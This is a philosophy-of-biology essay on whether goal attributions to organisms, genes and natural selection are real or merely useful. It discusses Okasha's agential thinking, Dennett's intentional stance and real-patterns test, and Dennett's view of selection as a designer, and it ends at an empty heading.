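# Realism and instrumentalism about the goals of organisms, genes and natural selection

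## What it means to say that an organism or a gene has a goal

Biologists often explain what living things do by naming goals. They write that a swallow flies south because it wants to escape the cold, that a gene acts in its own interest, or that natural selection designed the eye for seeing. Each of these is a goal attribution, a statement that something wants, aims at or tries to bring about an outcome. Taken literally, some of these statements are false, since a gene has no wishes. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements still describe something in nature or whether biologists keep them only because they are useful.

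Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, uses this case to distinguish explanations that are easy to confuse. A physiologist could say that hormones drive the bee to eat the eggs. An evolutionary biologist could say that the behaviour evolved because it leads the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. Or the same biologist could say that the workers want the queen's offspring to be reared.

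The hormone answer is a proximate explanation, because it describes the mechanism that produces the behaviour now. The evolutionary answer is an ultimate explanation, because it tells us why the behaviour evolved. The two are compatible, and a full account of the bee's behaviour would include both.

Ultimate explanations of this sort rest on natural selection. Organisms in a population differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and variants whose bearers leave more offspring become more common over generations. Fitness is roughly how well an organism survives and reproduces. Honeybee workers, however, leave most of the reproduction to the queen. To explain social behaviour like this, biologists often use a wider measure, inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives.

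The answer about what the workers want sounds proximate, as though a desire inside the bee caused the eating. Okasha rejects that reading, writing that "the bee does not really want anything," because a honeybee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. On his account, the answer restates the ultimate explanation in psychological words, and "goal" in it refers to what the behaviour evolved to achieve. Biologists describe other animals the same way, as when they say that female rats kill malformed offspring because the rats know the pups won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Readers may mistake the ultimate claim for a proximate one and credit the animal with a thought it never had.

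With genes there is less room for that mistake. In the red fire ant, workers with one genotype at a gene labelled Gp-9 decapitate queens that have a different genotype there. The philosopher Robert Wilson, in a review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, sketches how a biologist might put this: one variant of the gene has the goal of eliminating its competitor, and gets there by making workers kill the queens that carry it. A stretch of DNA has no nervous system in which to look for the desire, so if the sentence is true at all, something other than psychology makes it true. (Wilson himself doubts that the case calls for a gene with a goal, since one could as well give the goal to the ants.)

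### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached goals through prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), he asked how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move, and in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), he extended the answer to people, animals and household appliances. He distinguished three strategies for prediction, which he called stances.

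Taking the physical stance means predicting what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when he predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. The physical stance works for everything in principle, but a chess computer has too many relevant physical variables for anyone to follow in practice.

To take the design stance is to ignore the physics and assume that the thing works as somebody or something designed it to. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The prediction holds as long as the clock works as designed. If the clock were filled with liquid helium, to use Dennett's example, you would have to go back to physics to predict what it would do.

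To take the intentional stance is to treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The predictor works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and which desires, then expects it to do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to look for the strongest move and assume the machine would play it. Such a prediction is riskier than one from the design stance because it can fail not only when the machine breaks down, but also when the machine runs perfectly and its design is poor.

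Dennett applied the intentional stance widely. In his examples, a clam that "believes" there is danger keeps its shell shut until something "convinces" it that the danger has passed, and a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. He also reports that an electrician protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can sometimes be tricked into taking a worse one. If the stance works on lightning, the mere fact that it works on a bee tells us little about bees. For Dennett, though, a true believer is a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in great quantity, not just occasionally.

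In 1971 Dennett argued that we can predict organisms' behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to them because natural selection has shaped them. Suppose travellers reach a distant planet and find unfamiliar things moving about and multiplying. If selection has been at work there, those things will mostly respond to common events in ways that help them propagate. The travellers can therefore estimate which goals would suit such creatures and which information would be useful to them, and predict their behaviour from that. Dennett admitted that the method is circular, because we infer a creature's desires by assuming its beliefs, and its beliefs by assuming its desires. These inferences are constrained only by the creature's needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that selection has designed it well.

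So the three accounts of the honeybee don't correspond exactly to the three stances. A stance is a way to predict what the bee will do next, while the ultimate explanation is about the bee's ancestors. But a history of selection gives the predictor a reason to expect the design stance and the intentional stance to yield accurate predictions.

### Function and goal

A goal is different from a function. The function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, so anything that evolved by selection can have a function, including a bone or a colour. Only things that happen or things that act can have goals. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

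When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two are often the same. Okasha notes that if a bird dances to win a mate, it makes almost no difference whether a biologist calls winning the mate the function of the dance or its goal. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the two can also differ, giving the example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright took the goal of the movement to be a constant level of light, which one could establish by experimenting with lamps. He said its function was to maintain a constant supply of oxygen, the level of which normally varies with the sunlight.

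Okasha agrees that light is the main cue the plankton follow, but points out that the benefit is unlikely to be oxygen. The leading hypothesis is that the movement keeps them away from predators. Okasha still accepts part of the point, because the behaviour tracks light while its evolutionary benefit lies in something else that goes along with light.

Wright also claimed that a function could be a further consequence of reaching the goal, but Okasha disagrees. Suppose a behaviour b brings about the goal g, which in turn brings about a benefit c. If selection favours b because of c, then g also contributes to fitness, through c, and a biologist could equally well call g the function. The choice between them is partly a matter of convention. The plankton are different because the light and the benefit merely occur together, and a lamp in a tank could in principle separate them.

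Another, more important difference between goals and functions is that a behaviour's goal can usually be attributed to the whole animal, but its function can't always be. The goal of a swallow's migration is to reach warmer places, so that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. When a meerkat gives an alarm call, the call has a function, but the goal of alerting the group belongs to the animal itself. Inferring an animal's goal from the functions of its many traits requires assuming that the traits serve roughly the same end, a condition that Okasha calls unity of purpose.

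### Where biologists attribute goals

The contrast between traits with functions and animals with goals fits evolutionary explanation best. Biologists also use the word "goal" with other meanings in other settings, and Okasha distinguishes three contexts.

The oldest of these debates, from the mid-twentieth century, concerned goal-directed processes. The biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel both asked what a tadpole's development into a frog has in common with a salmon's return to its home stream, or with the way the human body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. All of these processes reach an endpoint despite disturbances. Nagel wanted a definition that would include them but exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. In this debate, a process inside an animal can have a goal even if the animal knows nothing about it.

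Students of animal behaviour use a more demanding definition, on which behaviour is goal-directed when it comes from a mental representation of the goal, something like a belief and a desire. Piping plovers feign a broken wing when a predator comes near the nest, and they adjust the display closely to the predator's position and movement. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau concluded that the plover wants to lead the intruder away from its young. This is a claim about the proximate cause of the behaviour, and experiments can support or count against such claims. Experiments indicate, for example, that Portia spiders follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision when they take detours around obstacles to reach prey, even though they lose sight of the prey on the way and appear to have planned the route.

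The remaining context is evolutionary explanation, which includes the honeybee case. Here biologists treat an evolved organism as if it were an agent pursuing survival or reproduction, and its traits as strategies to that end. Okasha calls this agential thinking in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. The organism need not be capable of intelligent behaviour. In an example that Wilson picks out, the cactus has the goal of surviving, and its spines are a strategy against animals that would eat it.

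Agential thinking comes in two types, depending on what is treated as the agent. In type 1 it is something that evolved, such as a cactus, a bee or a gene, and in type 2 it is natural selection itself. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit, 2021) gives the popular version of type 2, in which "mother nature" chooses the best traits and discards the worst. The types are easy to confuse because the same adaptation can be described in either way. One can say that the cactus uses its spines to protect itself, or that selection gave the cactus spines in order to protect it. According to Wilson, Okasha finds type 1 well grounded on the whole, but thinks that type 2 often goes too far and causes confusion.

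### Realism, instrumentalism and projectivism

Realism about goals is the view that some goal attributions state facts that hold whether or not anyone finds the attributions useful. A realist need not think that honeybees have desires. They can treat "the workers want the queen's offspring reared" as a loose way to state something that would be true even if no biologist had ever thought of it, about what the behaviour evolved to do and how it fits with the bee's other traits.

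For an instrumentalist, goal attributions are tools for prediction and need not be true. Someone who supposes that the worker bees want the queen's offspring reared will expect them to eat eggs laid by workers and spare those laid by the queen. If the bees do this, the supposition has been useful for prediction, and the instrumentalist sees no further question about whether they really have the goal. Dennett's early paper leans towards this view. He calls the decision to adopt the intentional stance "pragmatic" and dismisses doubts about whether the chess computer really has beliefs, because the predictions are the same whatever one calls the things ascribed to it. Ten years later he described belief as "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can discern. He came to call this position mild realism.

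Projectivism holds that people read goals into nature because certain processes remind them of deliberate action. When a worker bee removes an egg, the biologist sees a plan because a person with a plan for the colony might do the same. Okasha distinguishes a strict version, which would remove such language from science as anthropomorphism, from a tolerant one, which keeps it as a heuristic for finding hypotheses. Tolerant projectivists and instrumentalists will mostly agree about how to treat such language, but projectivism also offers an explanation of why people are drawn to it.

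There is some evidence for that story. Okasha cites studies which suggest that humans, from a young age, see intention and purpose where there is none. A cautious realist might reply that we should not put too much weight on this, and the reply seems right. A bias towards seeing goals explains why people would attribute them even if there were none, but it doesn't show that any particular attribution is false.

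Whether organisms really have goals is still disputed. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay on whether organisms are agents, takes the realist side. It holds that a hare running from a fox is really trying to escape, and had no such goal before the fox appeared. In the same essay, the philosopher and biologist James DiFrisco replies that talk of an organism's decisions is only a "convenient and compact way" to refer to the mechanism that produces the behaviour. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, had already argued against the stronger claim that neither mechanisms nor adaptation by natural selection can explain the agency of organisms, finding no support for it in current biology.

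The hare example is persuasive mainly as a claim about proximate causes. A hare notices where the fox and the cover are and chooses a direction on the spot. This implies nothing about a cactus, or about a bee whose behaviour is as rigid as Okasha describes. The example also doesn't refute DiFrisco's point, because a sufficiently complicated mechanism could do everything the hare does.

A person can consistently be a realist about the hare's attempt to escape, an instrumentalist about the "interests" of a gene and a projectivist about mother nature. Okasha's own views also vary by subject. He doubts that the goal-directed processes of the old debate form a natural kind, a class that exists independently of how we sort things, and suspects that they may share only the reaction they provoke in us. He thinks that some animals probably do act on represented goals. His view of evolutionary explanation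 falls in between. He holds that the honeybee wants nothing, but that treating organisms as agents captures "a real pattern in nature" that talk of functions alone would miss. Whether that makes him a realist about the bee's goal depends on what it takes for a pattern to be real.

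## Dennett's test for a real pattern

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test for whether a pattern is real. He wanted to settle a question about whether beliefs exist. He thought there was room for a milder position than the one most philosophers of mind held, which was that beliefs either exist or don't, with nothing in between. He began with cases that have nothing to do with minds.

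A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, so nobody could find a lorry's by taking the lorry apart. But anyone who wants to know whether the loaded lorry will tip over on a bend needs to know where that point is. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity in earlier work, and two philosophers objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought that centres of gravity were useful fictions, and so a poor model for something Dennett took to be real, while Fred Dretske thought that centres of gravity were real.

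Dennett replied that one can define any number of such points. His "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. It exists in whatever sense a centre of gravity exists, but it is useless, whereas centres of gravity help physicists represent real forces. He set aside whether abstract objects exist in some ultimate sense and asked only whether beliefs are as real as centres of gravity or electrons.

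### Six frames of dots

Dennett then printed six small pictures, which he called frames A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots and began as the same design, with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along every row. This design, which he named "bar code", looks like five black squares side by side. His program then added varying amounts of noise to the frames by turning some dots the wrong colour. Frame D is almost perfect. Frames A and C both have 25% noise, but the wrong dots are in different places. Frame F has so much noise that nobody can see the squares.

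Dennett said the bars are no longer there in F, even though the same program produced all six frames, because a pattern is by definition something that an observer could in principle recognise. To make "in principle" exact, he asked how much information it would take to send a frame to someone who can't see it. The sender could go through the dots one at a time and say whether each is black or white. This list, called the bit map, takes one bit (a single yes or no) for each dot, or 900 bits in all, and it works for any arrangement of dots.

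The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a random series as one that has no description much shorter than the series itself. Dennett turned this into a test. A pattern is real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it". The sender can't cheat by agreeing to call the frames A to F and sending a single letter, because the code has to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, and to tell all of those apart each name would need 900 bits.

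Dennett didn't work out how large the saving is, so the arithmetic here is an addition to his text. He imagined describing frame D as bar code with a list of exceptions, "dots 57, 88" and so on. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits. At 1% noise there are nine wrong dots, which cost about 90 bits to list. At 25% noise there are 225, and listing them in this way would cost over 2,000 bits, more than twice the length of the bit map. The sender needs a better code. If p is the share of wrong dots and they fall at random, the best possible code for the exceptions needs on average about

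900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

| Share of wrong dots | Number of wrong dots | Bits for the exceptions | Saving on the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

At 50% noise, each dot is as likely to differ from the design as to match it, so knowing the design doesn't help anyone guess the dots. The sender still has to describe the bar code pattern, which makes the message slightly longer than the bit map, as Dennett said of frame F.

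Real image files behave in much the same way. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who compressed six 65-kilobyte checkerboard images, each noisier than the last. The compressed files took up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes. So data either have a pattern or don't, but the amount of pattern can vary.

In a small frame, whether a noisy pattern passes the test can depend on the language used to describe its design. Written in English at eight bits a character, "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white" takes 352 bits, more than the 170 bits saved at 25% noise. A more compact code would preserve the saving. The choice of language matters less with more data, because the sender describes the design only once while the saving keeps growing. In a frame of 9,000 dots with the same noise, the saving would be about 1,700 bits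 before subtracting the description of the design. Dennett did ask readers to think of a frame as a window on a much larger body of data.

Frame F probably does have a description shorter than 900 bits. As Dennett noted, a computer's random-number generator is really a short program, and anyone who has that program and its starting value can reproduce its output exactly. Frame F can therefore probably be described as bar code plus the generator that added the noise. No one could find that description by looking at the dots, but the definition, read literally, doesn't require anyone to find it.

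Dennett accepted that what people notice depends on their eyes, their training and how the data are presented. A reader could hardly tell one of the noisier frames from gibberish if it were written in hexadecimal digits. Expert chess players recall a position from a real game far better than one with the same pieces placed at random, while beginners find both equally hard. Dennett thought that creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that we can't, and that those patterns "would be there all along". No general method can find them, because the length of the shortest possible description is not computable, as Gładziejewski (2025) points out in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*. Finding a short description proves that the data have a pattern, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they have none.

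### A chess player made of cells

Dennett used the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented, to move from patterns of dots to beliefs. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time advances in steps. Every cell has eight neighbours. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is in the next step. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise, it will be off. This rule is the entire physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies it can predict every later state with certainty.

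Some groups of cells behave in ways that the rule doesn't make obvious. Three cells in a row become a column, then a row again, and keep alternating until something disturbs them. The glider, a group of five cells, returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. A group called an eater can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can predict much of what will happen without calculating individual cells. These predictions hold only "usually", because stray debris can break the objects involved.

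A glider is a real pattern by Dennett's test, because the description in terms of moving gliders is far shorter than a list of cells. It passes the test even though it isn't obvious whether gliders really move, since cells never change position and a glider soon consists of entirely different cells.

Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of gliders, eaters and similar parts could work as a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any computer program. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, a screen showing it would be three kilometres across. Since such a machine could run any program, it could play chess against itself.

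Someone who saw this enormous array without explanation would probably make nothing of it. Once an observer guesses that it is a computer, they can take the design stance, ignoring the gliders and following the machine's symbols and states. If they then work out that it is playing chess, they can take the intentional stance, looking for the best move and expecting the pattern of cells that represents it. Dennett compared finding white's best move in your head with calculating a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. This shortcut saves calculation, but it can fail if the program plays badly or debris breaks the machine.

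We know the physics in this example completely, so ignorance of it can't be why we talk about chess. The chess description still picks out something that a list of cells would leave out.

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, a chapter in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), the philosopher James Ladyman argues that the Game of Life is a misleading model for science. The cells provide the only data in which anyone could find a glider, whereas an object in science usually shows up in several independent ways. Physicists who had doubted that atoms exist, for example, were persuaded when quite different experiments gave the same figure for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance. This criticism of the example seems fair, and it suggests a stricter standard for goals. A goal inferred from an animal's behaviour alone has less support than one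 that its anatomy also points to.

### Simple patterns with many errors

In Dennett's next example, Jones and Brown bet on which dot will come next in a noisy series. Jones bets on bar code and allows for a high rate of error. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated, but he is wrong only about 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that Brown has to work very hard for each prediction, while he can place more bets and is getting just as rich. He argues that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

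Gładziejewski shows how to put a number on this exchange. He adds the length of a model to the length of the corrections it needs, and the lowest total wins. His data are the 16 digits 0110111001101110. To keep things simple, he counts one bit for each wrong digit and nothing for the instruction to repeat. "Repeat 01 eight times" costs 2 bits for the model and 10 for errors, 12 in total. "Repeat 01101111 twice" costs 8 and 2, or 10 in total, and copying out the whole string costs 16. So the model of middling length is the best of the three. (Repeating 01101110 twice would be better still, since it gives the exact string for 8 bits.)

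The lowest total needn't be the best choice for a particular user, though. Gładziejewski treats how well a description fits the data as a mathematical fact, but says that how much detail to lose, how many errors to tolerate and how much calculation to do depend on the observer's aims and limits. Dennett thought scientists make such choices all the time, for example when engineers use Newton's mechanics rather than Einstein's, or when biologists speak of a single gene "for" a trait.

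Two patterns in the same data can also have different causes. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister 2026) gives an example from oceanography. The simplest pattern in the height of the sea is a flattened globe, about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which results from the earth's rotation. This pattern fits the measurements with large errors. A more complicated pattern has broad hills and valleys, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the earth. The sea around Iceland, for example, stands some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds add smaller patterns. A realist can accept all of these patterns as real.

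### Mild realism and its neighbours

Dennett placed his own view, mild realism, among those of four other philosophers. Three of them agreed with him that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires describes a real pattern, at least well enough to give reliable predictions. The fourth, Richard Rorty, held that the pattern was only in the eyes of the beholders.

Dennett asked how Rorty would explain the difference between this kind of talk and astrology. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, and their followers agree with them. But nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, Dennett wrote, only by selling them to others. People constantly succeed in predicting each other from beliefs and desires. Agreement among them can't explain that success, because whether someone ducks when you throw a brick at him doesn't depend on what the onlookers have agreed.

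Paul Churchland admitted that predictions based on beliefs work, but expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would no longer think beliefs exist. Dennett granted that a detailed enough description of the brain would predict much of what now looks like noise, but doubted that it would be usable. If the new description were nearly as long as the bit map of the brain, people would have no reason to stop describing each other in terms of beliefs, just as they have no reason to replace talk of tables and chairs with talk of particles.

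Jerry Fodor demanded structures in the brain that match beliefs, but Dennett argued that a neat pattern doesn't require a neat process behind it. He made another set of frames by scattering black dots around five points along each row. He then repeatedly placed a small window at random and gave every dot inside it the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars gradually appeared, although no step specified a bar. Natural selection can have a similar effect. Birds' wings follow principles of aerodynamics that aren't represented anywhere in the bird.

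Some readers took this to mean that beliefs have no effects of their own. Dennett answered with the example of a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. Ordinary experiments can test this, so for Dennett the pattern has causal power.

### Two interpretations of Ella

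Donald Davidson's view was closest to Dennett's, and their disagreement shows how mild Dennett's realism is. Both accepted that two people could interpret someone's beliefs in different ways with no fact to decide between them. Davidson found this harmless, just as temperature is no less real because the same reading can be given as 32 in Fahrenheit or 0 in Celsius.

Dennett thought the comparison failed because the two temperature scales never give different predictions. He described two interpreters, again called Brown and Jones, who each have a system for predicting a woman called Ella. The systems attribute mostly the same beliefs and desires to her. Both men predict her well but make some mistakes, and when their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones. Neither can find any regularity in these successes and failures that would let him improve his system.

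Suppose Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argued that even if she does, this doesn't show that Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Jones can treat the death as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Somebody who examined her closely in the last moments would have found evidence for Brown's prediction, but only by leaving the intentional stance and looking at the details of her body and brain. Over the long run, there may be two different and equally real patterns, and the observer then chooses between them on practical grounds.

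An instrumentalist could welcome this, because if the choice between "Ella wants to die" and "Ella doesn't want to die" is a practical one, neither sentence states a fact that holds whether or not anyone finds it useful. Dennett did hold that some interpretations are wrong, and that one can tell because their defenders need ever stranger excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. Her behaviour also does contain patterns as compact and reliable as the ones Brown and Jones use. But that is a fact about the whole system of attributions, and doesn't make each attribution in it true.

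The example is less convincing than Dennett's general point. A choice of dinner has few consequences, so an interpreter can get it wrong and lose only one bet. But an intention to die would normally affect much else that Ella says, plans and avoids, so an interpreter who missed it should lose many bets, and a tie would be hard to sustain. Dennett claimed only that such ties are possible, and he gave no real example.

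A realist could respond by counting as fact only what all equally good interpretations share. This would keep most of what Brown and Jones say about Ella, but leave open the question that anyone who knew her would most want answered.

### Does a short description show that something exists?

A program that makes .zip files can shorten a novel without representing anything about the plot. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) grants this but adds that the program has still found real patterns in how often strings of letters recur. So being able to compress data shows that they have some structure, but not which one. Two short descriptions of the same animal could both pass Dennett's test even if only one of them mentions a goal.

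A short description may also fit only the data it was based on. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which applies Dennett's test to neural networks, treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for a real pattern. The regularity must hold in other data from the same source.

Ladyman and the philosopher Don Ross had included this demand in their 2007 definition. As McAllister quotes it, a pattern must be "projectible", meaning it supports predictions about cases nobody has yet observed. It must also have an encoding of lower "logical depth" than the bit map, where logical depth is roughly the amount of computation needed to produce the data from a short description. No other real pattern of lower depth may yield the same predictions. Ladyman and Ross wanted to stop real patterns from multiplying without limit, and to stop their reality from depending on how much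 noise an observer will tolerate.

McAllister objects that this last condition allows only one real pattern in any set of data, which would rule out most of the patterns in the height of the sea. That reading seems too strong, because the condition rules out a pattern only when a simpler one predicts as much. The flattened globe can't predict the difference in sea height between Iceland and Sri Lanka, so the condition doesn't rule out the more complicated pattern.

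He himself concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. One can write any data as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. Prediction can't separate the real patterns from the bogus ones, he argues, because every pattern also occurs in new data at some level of noise, and any cut-off for noise is arbitrary. Brevity can't separate them either. Suppose that a pattern with a genuine cause gives the shortest description of some data. By rearranging the other causes, an experimenter could produce new data that a bogus pattern describes more briefly, even though the genuine cause is still operating.

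Neither argument seems to defeat the original test. Its cut-off is the length of the bit map, which nobody chose for convenience, and most patterns one could subtract from the data leave a remainder so long that the full description is no shorter than the bit map. If an experimenter arranges the other causes so that the supposedly bogus pattern fits, that arrangement is a cause of the pattern. McAllister is right that the test can miss something real, because enough noise will hide the effect of a genuine cause, as it hides the bars in frame F.

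Millhouse raised a different problem in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). According to a Santa Fe Institute summary, he argues that compressibility isn't enough because scientists often have to interpret their data first and can read a pattern into it in the process. For example, researchers once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner to warn colleagues against over-interpreting scans, and obtained a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives.

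Millhouse therefore proposes to measure how complex the mapping from the physical system to the pattern has to be. The more complex the mapping, the less real the pattern. An earlier paper, *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), applies the idea to computers. There, an interpretation pairs the states of a physical system with the states of an abstract machine, and the two must also correspond in what they would do with other inputs. Geometry Matters quotes Millhouse as explaining that such a mapping is simple when the physical states that stand for one machine state resemble each other and differ from those that stand for another.

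The Game of Life shows what Millhouse's criterion adds. Suppose someone claims that a patch of randomly flickering cells is playing a famous game of chess, and produces a list that pairs each step with a move. A long enough list can match any flicker to any game, but the information about the game then comes from the list rather than the cells. For the machine built out of gliders, one short set of rules translates every position. Dennett could reject the flicker too, since the list can't be used to predict anything after its last entry. Millhouse's criterion also compares the inner states of a model with those of the system, so it can distinguish two programs that make the same moves but work quite differently inside. However, applying it to a belief would take a detailed account of the believer's inner states, which nobody has for a human brain.

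Even a perfect measure would not settle what the word "real" adds. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, defends Dennett's approach for physics. On this approach, a fluid is a pattern in the behaviour of atoms, and it counts as real because theories of fluids explain and predict so much. But he warns that if "real" only means that it is useful to talk in a certain way, realism about patterns becomes instrumentalism again, about solid matter as well as beliefs.

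Wallace replies that physicists can derive the equations for fluids from the behaviour of atoms, given some further assumptions. The equations hold approximately as a matter of mathematical fact, whether or not anyone finds them useful, and only the choice of words to describe that fact is partly practical. He hesitates to extend this argument beyond physics, because other sciences depend much more on ordinary language. This is a serious limitation for goals, since nobody has derived a claim such as "the workers want the queen's offspring reared" from the physics of bees.

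A goal attribution also has to improve on the bit map and on other descriptions that mention no goal. Dennett's electrician said that lightning wants to find the best way to ground, which is shorter than tracking every charge. But "lightning tends to take the easiest path to ground" is about as short, gives the same predictions and mentions no wants. The pattern is real, but it gives no reason to prefer the description that includes a goal.

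Okasha's claim that treating organisms as agents captures a real pattern could pass this stricter comparison. If an organism's traits all serve one end, stating that end is shorter than listing every function, and it lets a biologist predict the functions of unstudied traits. The saving shrinks if the traits work against each other, because the description must then list more exceptions, as it must for bar code when the noise increases.

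## Natural selection described as a designer

Charles Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that natural selection is "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation, rejecting what is bad and preserving what is good. He based the comparison on breeders, who choose which animals and plants will reproduce. In later editions he used the phrase "survival of the fittest" to avoid suggesting a conscious choice. Popular writers on evolution still often call the chooser Mother Nature. The geneticist Richard Lewontin complained in *The New York Review of Books* that the metaphor has misled scientists as well as the public.

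Okasha calls treating selection itself as an agent type 2 agential thinking. Dennett defended it for decades. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he claimed that when people explain an adaptation and when they explain an action, "there is just one sort of explanation here". We explain why a hiker carries a waterproof by mentioning the rain it will keep off, and a biologist explains why a duck oils its feathers by mentioning the water the oil keeps out. In both cases the explainer looks for the benefit of the behaviour and assumes that the behaviour occurs because of it. Dennett accepted that this is an idealisation, since people aren't perfectly rational and selection doesn't always find the best design. He attributed the apparent differences between the two cases mainly to the enormous difference in timescale.

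### Reasons that nobody thought of

Dennett argued that there can be a reason for a trait, such as the oil on a duck's feathers, even if no mind ever thought of it. He called this a free-floating rationale. One of his examples, from 1983, was a ground-nesting bird that pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes close. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow 2014) quotes the reasoning Dennett wrote out on the bird's behalf. The bird can't protect her chicks from a predator that has found them, and this predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. It would chase her instead, but only if it thought it had a fair chance of catching her, which it would if she seemed unable to fly. So she should feign a broken wing.

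Dennett didn't believe that any bird reasons like this. On the evolutionary account, birds in earlier generations varied in how they behaved near a predator, and those that happened to flutter as if injured lost fewer chicks. Their offspring inherited the behaviour. Any explanation of why the display occurs when it does has to mention that it deceives predators, because the deception saved chicks. Dennett asked who had recognised this, and answered: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

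Ristau's plovers may well want to lead the predator away. But the rationale would be the same for a bird that performed the display as a fixed reflex, and it would hold even if no biologist had ever noticed it. It can also be tested. If the display evolved because it deceives predators, it should be most common in birds whose nests predators can easily reach, and occur mainly while there are eggs or chicks to protect.

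### A filter and an engineer

Dennett wrote the 1993 paper in reply to the philosophers Jon Ringen and Jonathan Bennett. Ringen thought biologists could establish what selection had favoured without asking what Mother Nature had in mind. Bennett thought we could work out what an animal has in mind without knowing how it evolved. If both were right, what Dennett treated as a single kind of explanation would be two unrelated kinds.

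Ringen argued that if a system really has a purpose, knowing that purpose should let us predict how the system will respond to new circumstances. Natural selection doesn't meet this standard, because it can only filter the variants that arise. It tends to spread useful ones, but variants arise whether or not they would be useful, and the right one may never appear. Dennett agreed, and quoted with approval a remark by Lewontin that selection has no foresight.

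Dennett denied that engineers are different in kind from natural selection. Some engineers are slow and stuck in their habits, and adopt a good solution only if it happens to occur to them. Others are much cleverer, but none can be relied on to find the right answer in every new situation. He compared a system with perfect purposes to a frictionless bearing, an ideal that real things only approximate.

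Foresight doesn't guarantee success, but it lets an engineer discard a bad design before building it. Selection tests even the stupidest options on live animals, as von Bülow points out, and can't accept a worse design now for the sake of a better one later. Engineers and selection also differ in where their candidate designs come from. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten*, draws a similar contrast between evolution and human learning. People can try something because it seems likely to work, whereas a mutation is no more likely to appear because it would be useful. This looks like a difference in kind, since even a dull engineer sometimes tries things because they seem likely to work.

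Ringen had also discussed snails whose flatworm parasites castrate them. He thought that principles of optimal design predict that the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett objected that there are "no guarantees, only the rationales of hindsight." If the snails don't evolve that response, he argued, the parasites may wipe out both the snails and themselves, or the two species may settle into a long-lasting cycle.

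This reply creates a problem for someone who takes the intentional stance towards selection, because the stance is meant for making predictions, and hindsight can't provide them. Biologists can predict some evolution, for instance that insects will become resistant if farmers keep spraying them with the same poison. But that prediction comes from the filter itself, because the resistant insects survive the spray and breed.

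Bennett wanted a test for when an animal literally has a purpose. He held that if an animal digs in one place, climbs in another and pounces in a third, and these situations have nothing in common except that each action gets it food, we may say it literally has the aim of getting food. Dennett answered that another theorist could treat "getting food" as shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. They agreed that we can expect to find more items on the list because evolution or learning has probably equipped the animal with them. That gives us a reason to look at evolution when we attribute purposes to animals, but not to think that evolution has purposes of its own.

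### Selection can lower average fitness

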